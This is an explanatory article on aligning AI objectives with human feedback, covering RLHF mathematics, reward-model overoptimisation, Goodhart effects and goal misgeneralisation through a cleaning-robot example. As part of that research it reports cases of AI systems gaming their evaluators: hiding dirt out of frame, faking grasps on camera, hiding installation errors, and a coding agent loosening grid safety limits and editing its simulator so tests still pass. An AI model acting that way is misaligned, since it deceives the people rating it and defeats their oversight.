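# Using learned representations to align an AI agent's objectives with human feedback

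## What people value, what they report and what an agent pursues

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as concerned with the objectives of AI systems more than their capabilities. Many systems learn their objectives partly from human feedback. People rate or compare what a system does, and training makes the highly rated kinds of behaviour more likely. This helps when nobody can write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. Any formula for success would have to use the robot's sensor data, and a simple one will often reward behaviour that people do not want.

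Feedback can also mislead, and a set of ratings may fit several different goals. One proposal is to use the internal representations of the world that a system forms as it learns. If some of them match concepts that people use, training might be able to tie the system's goal to one of these shared concepts.

A hypothetical robot cleans the rooms of a house. When it finishes a room, it takes one photograph and sends it, with a short caption, to a person elsewhere, who rates the result. The robot also has other sensors, including one for dust, and keeps a full record of each job, but the rater never sees this record. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot in much the same way. The paper notes that a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through.

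### Four things that can come apart

The true objective is what the people giving feedback want, whether or not they can state it or observe it. For the robot, suppose that this is a clean room. Feedback is the ratings, comparisons, corrections or demonstrations they supply. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true objective, in this case a score that a program computes from the robot's record of a job. The internal objective is whatever the trained robot's own computation selects actions to achieve.

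A trained agent may have no internal objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which a designer optimised to keep water in the bottle but which does not itself search for ways to do so. A trained robot could likewise just follow habits that happened to score well. Hubinger and colleagues attribute a learned objective to a system only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and picks those that do well by some internal standard. They admit it is unclear whether such search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

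Any two of the four can differ. Some of these gaps have established names. For two that do not, this section uses "reporting error" and "fitting error".

| Gap between | Name | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| True objective and feedback | Reporting error | The rater approves a room with dirt outside the photograph |
| Feedback and proxy objective | Fitting error | No rater ever compared dim rooms, and their scores come out far too high |
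| True objective and proxy objective | Outer alignment | A room that people would call dirty gets a high score |
| Proxy objective and internal objective | Inner alignment | The score tracks clean rooms, but the robot pursues bare floors |
| Feedback and internal objective | No settled name | The robot pursues bare floors, and raters mark down a room with everything piled on the bed |
| True objective and internal objective | Alignment as a whole | People want clean rooms, and the robot pursues bare floors |

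Reporting error has several causes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with raters who see only part of what happened. A rater who sees everything may still lack the competence to judge it. For example, nobody can tell by looking whether a worktop is free of bacteria. People also lack full access to their own values, so even a competent rater with a complete view might be unable to quantify how far a wiped shelf makes up for a disturbed pile of papers.

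OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment in which the evaluators' partial view caused a problem. They watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged its attempts to grasp objects. The hand learned to move in front of the object from the camera's viewpoint, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand held nothing. Someone had to notice this before the researchers could fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

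Outer alignment covers both reporting error and fitting error, but the total error is not simply their sum. A program fitted to thousands of ratings can average out individual raters' random mistakes, though not mistakes that every rater makes. Its score may therefore be closer to the true objective than a single rating is.

Inner alignment is a different kind of problem because it can remain even when the proxy is perfect. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. During training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same moves, so an agent with either goal earns full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the learned objective is not guaranteed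 to coincide with the training cost, since the two only have to agree on the training data.

Researchers draw the line between outer and inner alignment in different places. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, and counts the choice of training situations as part of the proxy. Its example is a cow detector that learns from pictures of cows in grassy fields and then misses a cow on sand. By this definition, the red doors are a fault in the proxy. Ji and colleagues add that real cases can be hard to classify. A language model that gives a harmful answer may have learned the wrong goal from sound feedback, or its raters may have given high marks to harmful answers that seemed helpful. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but better ratings would help in the second and might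 do nothing in the first.

### How training from human feedback works

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a human overseer watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. In some domains, people found this easier than giving an absolute score. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

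The next step fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts the feedback and can then score behaviour that nobody has rated. Write $x$ for the situation (the room as the robot found it), $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two ways of handling it, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is older than machine learning of this kind, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_1$:

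$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen behaviour and $y_r$ the rejected one, training lowers the loss

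$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The formula also idealises human judgement by assuming that mistakes vanish when one option is much better than the other. Real people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

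Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) the quantity to maximise takes this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of what the policy does, and the other is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own behaviour, so it grows when the policy often does things that the earlier model would rarely have done. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Christiano and colleagues' agents started by acting at random and had no earlier competence to preserve, but language models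 do. Staying close also matters because the reward model's scores are least trustworthy far from the behaviour that people compared, where a policy can score higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective.

Lambert describes a recipe for language models in which the model learns to follow instructions from examples before the reward model and reinforcement learning are introduced. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

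These formulas use people's choices in place of the true objective, which does not appear in them. They don't include the internal objective either, because they score what the policy does, regardless of how it computes its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, stresses that two models with identical behaviour can run radically different computations.

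### Representations and concepts

A neural network calculates in stages called layers. The robot's camera image enters as a list of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies a simple rule such as setting negative results to zero, and passes a new list on. Training adjusts the multipliers. The intermediate lists are called activations, and they are the network's representation of its input. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers can measure how close together the representations of different inputs are.

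A feature is one property encoded in a representation, often as a direction in the representation space. The standard example comes from early language models, where subtracting the list of numbers for "queen" from the list for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cautions against generalising from such cases. One set of word representations scored 75% on an early test of analogies but below 30% on a larger one. Some language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

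To look for a feature, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a concept from the activations. Lee and colleagues describe a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Simple probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes trained to tell "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. Simple probes could read the state of the board from the network, but only by using different categories from the ones the researchers had tried first. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature should change the related behaviour. They warn that a single direction that passes this test may be only part of how the network encodes the concept.

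An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for certain questions and discards the rest. For example, calling a floor "clean" summarises the positions of its crumbs and dust grains. That is enough to decide whether a baby can crawl on it, but it doesn't help someone find a lost earring.

Cleanliness is also a latent variable, a quantity in a model of the world that one infers rather than observes directly. A person looking at the photograph sees coloured dots and infers the state of the floor. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), much research on learning latent variables assumes that they really exist and cause the observations. The reward in RLHF is latent too, since Christiano and colleagues treat it as a hidden factor that explains the human's judgements. People's values mostly concern latent variables, since people care about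 the state of the floor and hardly at all about the dots.

An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. Lang and Forré formalize a person's ontology as a list of features that matter to them, where features are properties of what happened, not directions in a network. An outcome's value is the sum of these features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. Suppose a rater gives weight 3 to a clear floor, 2 to the absence of dust and 4 to leaving the owner's papers alone. The robot sweeps dust and papers together under the sofa. Only the floor condition holds, so the job is worth 3. The rater never knew about the papers, sees a tidy photograph and believes all three conditions hold. The feedback therefore reflects a value of 9, the same as if the robot had done the job properly. In this case the error comes entirely from the rater's beliefs, not their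 values.

### Three goals that fit the same ratings

Suppose the robot trains on ordinary rooms. In each comparison, the rater sees a photograph of a room the robot has scrubbed and a photograph of one it has left dirty. All the dirt is visible, the lens is clear and the captions contain no useful information. The rater always prefers the scrubbed room. The robot could learn at least three goals from these comparisons: "the room is clean", "the photograph looks clean" and "the rater approves".

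Each of these conditions can be turned into a reward model that gives a job 2 points if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. In every comparison, all three models score the scrubbed room 2 points higher, so each gives the rater's choice a probability of 88% and has a loss of about 0.127. They would still be tied after a million more comparisons of the same kind, because their scores differ only in situations that the training left out.

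| Situation | Room is clean | Photograph looks clean | Rater approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: scrubbed room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: dirt in plain view | No | No | No |
| Dirt behind the sofa, out of frame | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clean room, smudged lens | Yes | No | No |
| Visible stain, with a false caption calling it permanent | No | No | Yes |

The ambiguity arises twice. First, the reward model may learn any of the three, which is a matter of outer alignment. Second, even if the reward model learns "the room is clean", the policy trained on its scores may learn something else, as in the red door example, because a robot that pursues good-looking photographs scores just as well in ordinary rooms.

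Adding the unusual situations to the training set does not necessarily help. A rater who sees only photographs will approve the room with dirt behind the sofa, and that rating counts as evidence against the intended goal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general case, in which raters judge observations of what happened while the policy has access to the full state of the world. If each state always produces the same observation, then standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns to reward whatever looks good to the rater. In the paper's simplest example, an assistant that installs software learns to hide the error messages when an installation fails. The proof assumes that raters answer according to their beliefs and that the training method treats those beliefs as true. Real raters are less regular, but Lang and colleagues expect the practical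 problems to be at least as bad.

The three goals are tied only in how well they fit the ratings. A learning system favors some goals over others that fit its data equally well, because some are much easier to build from what it already represents. If cleanliness is already a feature inside the robot, a few ratings might be enough to connect it to the reward, while a goal that the robot would have to build from scratch could take many more. But a capable robot may well have features for photographs and for people's approval too. If the robot already represents "clean" as people do before the first rating arrives, does feedback pick out that concept or one of the others that fit the ratings equally well?

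## Why optimising a proxy objective goes wrong

In ordinary rooms, the cleaning robot behaves the same whether it pursues clean rooms or good photographs. The difference matters when training strongly optimises the score, because the highest scores often occur in unusual situations where a photograph can look good without the room being clean. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

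### When the proxy leaves something out

Suppose the robot has 100 minutes a day. It spends $a$ of them on the parts of the house that its photographs show and $b$ on everything else, so $a + b = 100$. Each extra minute in the same place helps less than the one before, and the true value of the day's work is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. The proxy is $\sqrt{a}$ alone.

| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy $\sqrt{a}$ | True value $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ |
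|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Between $a = 10$ and $a = 50$ the proxy and the true value rise together, so a designer who tested the robot only in that range would think the proxy was good. Moving from $a = 50$ to $a = 100$ raises the proxy from 7.07 to 10 but lowers the true value from 14.14 to 10. Most of that loss comes in the last ten minutes, which add 0.51 to the proxy and lower the true value by 2.65.

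Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so lowering one attribute always makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

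Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value reached may still be acceptable. The second theorem gives the condition for real harm. Suppose that, for every level of value $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set (closed and bounded). Then, however low $u$ is, optimisation eventually pushes the true value below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the compactness condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Compactness guarantees that one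 of the states worth at least $u$ has the highest proxy score among them. The swap from the first proof then produces a feasible state with a higher score, which must be worth less than $u$. The minutes example illustrates only the first theorem, because $b$ cannot drop below zero and the true value never drops below 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to limit the robot's impact by keeping every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, so that any rise in the proxy is also a rise in true value. If the robot starts with $a = 20$, $b = 50$ and 30 idle minutes, it can only put the idle time into $a$, which raises the true value from 11.54 to 14.14. But a robot that starts at $a = 10$ and $b = 90$ has no idle time, so it can't do anything, although moving minutes from $b$ to $a$ would help. It is also hard to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has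 written down.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. The person includes in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra value per unit of resource at the current state, and updates the proxy as the state changes. Starting from $a = 10$, the person would include the visible parts of the house and stop the robot when $a$ reaches 50. If the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in each new proxy while the robot holds the rest fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state.

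This second remedy assumes that the person sees the whole state at every check. A person who sees only photographs would keep naming only the visible parts of the house. The remedy also assumes that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the checks and doesn't interfere with them.

A designer might hope simply to write a more complete proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information it would have to contain. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed function $\hat r$ of outcomes, while people's true reward is $r^*$. To keep average performance at or above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$ must satisfy

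$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when an equally capable agent maximises a function unrelated to human wishes. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent can bring it about, and the attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these chances. The formula includes it because the proxy must specify enough safe fallbacks for when the preferred outcomes are impossible. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs about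 2.3 million bits, and a single comparison between two options supplies at most one bit.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning that one clean room is good gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within known clusters of outcomes. They still expect attainability to be tiny, because they assume that the outcomes in a cluster are possible or impossible together. That is reasonable for narrow clusters, but a broad one such as "the room is clean" is attainable in nearly every house, so the bound shrinks to a few bits. However, everything in the cluster must be about equally good, which isn't true of clean rooms if some of them have the owner's papers in the bin. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against specifying goals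 outcome by outcome, but a weaker one against tying a goal to a broad concept, provided the right concept exists.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that less capability can help. Under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy that, when optimised to a limited degree, outperforms the best policy chosen with no information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It does not specify how far to optimise a proxy that a designer already has.

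### How a proxy separates from its target

Leaving something out of a proxy objective is one way that optimising it can go wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways.

In the first, optimisation selects noise. If a proxy score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with mean zero, and both follow normal distributions, then

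$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When quality and noise vary equally, a job that scores 4 points above average is only about 2 points above average in quality. A higher score still means a better job on average, so noise of this kind cannot make the true objective fall.

Optimising a proxy objective can go wrong when it pushes a quantity to extreme values. More detergent makes a floor cleaner up to a point, but a reward model trained only on normal amounts may keep raising the score for more detergent even as the floor turns sticky. Gao and colleagues observed the same problem in language models that produced very long answers when people wanted short ones.

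Causal mistakes come from confusing an effect with its cause. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

The last route is gaming, where the agent manipulates the measurement. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that could.

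### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far they could optimise a language model against a reward model before performance on the true objective got worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between about 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

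They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and returns to zero when $d = 5$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall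 in $\alpha$ mainly to noise and the $\beta$ term mainly to extreme values.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models gave a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

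Similar curves appear with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A curve quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape of the curve.

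Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The reasoning treats training as a search for the best item in a random sample. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so letting $K$ grow faster than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

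To test the rule that peak gold reward grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Returns diminish fast under both logarithmic formulas, and under $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested under reinforcement learning.

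In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies against reward models that were language models judging pairs of short stories. The gold model was a larger judge fitted to Reddit votes. One policy, trained against a judge with 4 billion parameters, rose to 803 points on the gold model's rating scale and then fell to 501, below the 542 points of a policy whose judge had received no special training. In this setting, a weak penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked better than a strong one. Policies exceeded 1,100 points under the weakest penalty tested but stayed below 400 under the strongest.

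Fresh feedback can delay the peak. If a developer retrains the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, as long as the constants stay the same each time. The gain is logarithmic, so each new round adds less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which retraining also slowed overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

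All of these measurements use a model in place of the true objective, so they capture fitting error but miss reporting error completely. If the gold model itself rewarded good-looking photographs, a policy could keep raising its gold score without cleaning behind the sofa.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its errors on a fixed set of comparisons. But regret is what matters after optimisation. It is the gap between the highest true value a policy could have achieved and the true value it does achieve.

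Suppose the robot's original policy leaves the lights off in 1 job out of 1,000, and the reward model learns from jobs done by that policy. The model scores every well-lit job correctly, between 0 and 2, but gives dark jobs a score of 10 when they are worth 0. Its average error under the original policy is only 0.01. A policy that maximises this score switches off the lights in every job, so it scores 10 per job for work worth 0, a regret of 2. The average weights each error by how common it is in the data, and optimisation changes how common it is. Here it raised the share of dark jobs from 1 in 1,000 to all of them, which multiplied the average error by 1,000.

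A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the original probability of each kind of job by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Dark jobs get a weight of $0.001\,e^{10/\beta}$, and well-lit jobs together get at most $0.999\,e^{2/\beta}$, so most jobs are dark when $\beta$ is below about 1.16. At $\beta = 2$ the dark share falls to between 5% and 13%, but the penalty also limits improvement among well-lit jobs, because the probability of an excellent one relative to a worthless one rises by a factor of only 2.7.

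Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to the performance of the policy trained on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a verdict straight away. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the direct judges trained the policy that the gold model rated higher in 7 of 8 settings. This result is uncertain because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and because the gold model itself gives verdicts without reasoning, so its ratings may favour policies trained by similar judges. A different judge preferred the higher-rated policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. A comparison within one training recipe avoids the first problem. In that comparison, a reasoning judge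 with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make learning arbitrarily slow if the initial policy's typical outputs all get nearly the same score. A less accurate model with wider gaps between those scores can then produce faster progress on the true objective, at least for a while.

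### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

In the examples so far, the proxy was flawed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the reward was exactly what the designers intended. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

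The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "go right". A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it picked up a moved coin 59.13% of the time. An agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may come from getting killed or stuck less often.

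This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's abilities carry over to new situations but it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal must lead to the same behaviour as the intended one during training but to different behaviour later. Both conditions are common. The agent is then likely to learn whichever goal is easier, which here is moving right rather than reaching the coin.

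The agent went for the coin far more reliably when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. Better feedback alone would not have helped, because the feedback contained no mistakes to correct. More training on the same kind of levels would not have separated the two goals either, just as more training in ordinary rooms would not have done so for the robot.

That remedy depends on knowing what to vary. Langosco and colleagues had deliberately separated the coin from its position. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and human behaviour can similarly leave people's values undetermined.

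A little variety in training does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. In one maze experiment, researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for apples and lost it when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent but gave no reward. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The agent had never earned reward for a shield, so its training data contained enough information to distinguish the intended goal from one that included collecting shields. Training with episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

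These results describe behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. Finding out whether a model represents the difference between its proxy and the task requires experiments on its internals.

### Alignment as generalising to unseen proxies

If the trouble is that success in training does not extend to what people care about, one could try to measure and train that extension directly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed this in October 2026. Instead of a single proxy, they use a large collection of specific requirements. Each consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a policy $h$ that minimises the chance of violating a requirement drawn at random from the collection $\mathcal{T}$:

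$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big]$$

Developers would train on some requirements and hold others back as a test, as they already do with individual examples.

The thresholds address part of the problem in the minutes example. If the proxy is replaced by a requirement that $\sqrt{a}$ be at least 7, the robot meets it with 49 minutes and has no reason to take the rest from $b$. But $b$ stays unprotected until someone adds a requirement for it. If both have a threshold of 7, a 50–50 split passes. If both have a threshold of 8, they need 128 minutes in total, which is more than the robot has, so no policy can pass.

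Testing a finished policy takes relatively few examples. One of the paper's theorems concerns policies that violate more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requirements by a margin greater than $\gamma$, with losses scaled from 0 to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $\gamma$ is 0.1, a developer can limit the chance of passing such a policy to 5% by drawing 120 fresh requirements, trying 35 examples of each and insisting that all 120 pass. This takes 4,200 examples, however complicated the policy is. The developer has to finalise the policy first, because adjusting it in response to the results would invalidate the test.

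The method works on CoinRun if the collection includes levels with the coin in random places. If 2% of the requirements use such levels, 120 draws will include at least one of them about 91% of the time. If the draws include none, the agent that runs to the right passes every time. A 5% tolerance can also let an agent pass despite violating a rare requirement, even when the violation would be catastrophic.

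Guarantees are harder to obtain for training on requirements than for testing against them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a procedure that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a policy fails, retrains, and then picks at random among the resulting policies. They prove that this mixture satisfies every training requirement, assuming that some single policy could meet them all by a margin and that ordinary training comes close to the best policy for any weighting. The proof doesn't cover requirements left out of training. They leave open how many requirements an agent must train on before it will satisfy new ones, and the framework needs that result to become a method for alignment.

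They also do not specify where the collection of requirements comes from. They suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the system in training. The cleaning robot shows how serious a shared blind spot can be. Suppose there are thousands of requirements, for floors, shelves, windows and beds, and a person checks every one from a photograph. A robot that aims for good-looking photographs will satisfy the training requirements and the held-out ones equally well.

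## What human judgements leave undetermined about values

Whether other feedback would expose a robot that only aims for good-looking photographs depends on what each kind of feedback can reveal at best. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fit only one value of it. Comparisons come close to identifying what people want when raters see everything and choose in a way the learner knows in advance. In practice, both conditions usually fail.

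### Comparisons with a complete view

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be used to infer the gap between two scores from people's preferences. If people prefer one job to another 88% of the time, the gap must be 2 points, because no other gap predicts 88%. With enough comparisons of every possible pair of jobs, a learner could recover all the gaps. As Lang and colleagues explain, this determines the return (the total reward for a whole job) up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

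Comparisons of complete jobs do not determine when in the job rewards are given. Suppose one reward function gives 2 points at the end if the room is clean. Another does the same, but also gives 1 point when the floor is done and takes it back when the job ends. Every complete job earns the same total under both, so these comparisons cannot tell them apart, and the difference favours no policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons of complete jobs leave only this kind of shift undetermined, apart from rewards for situations that never arise. Comparisons of short clips rule out the shift as well.

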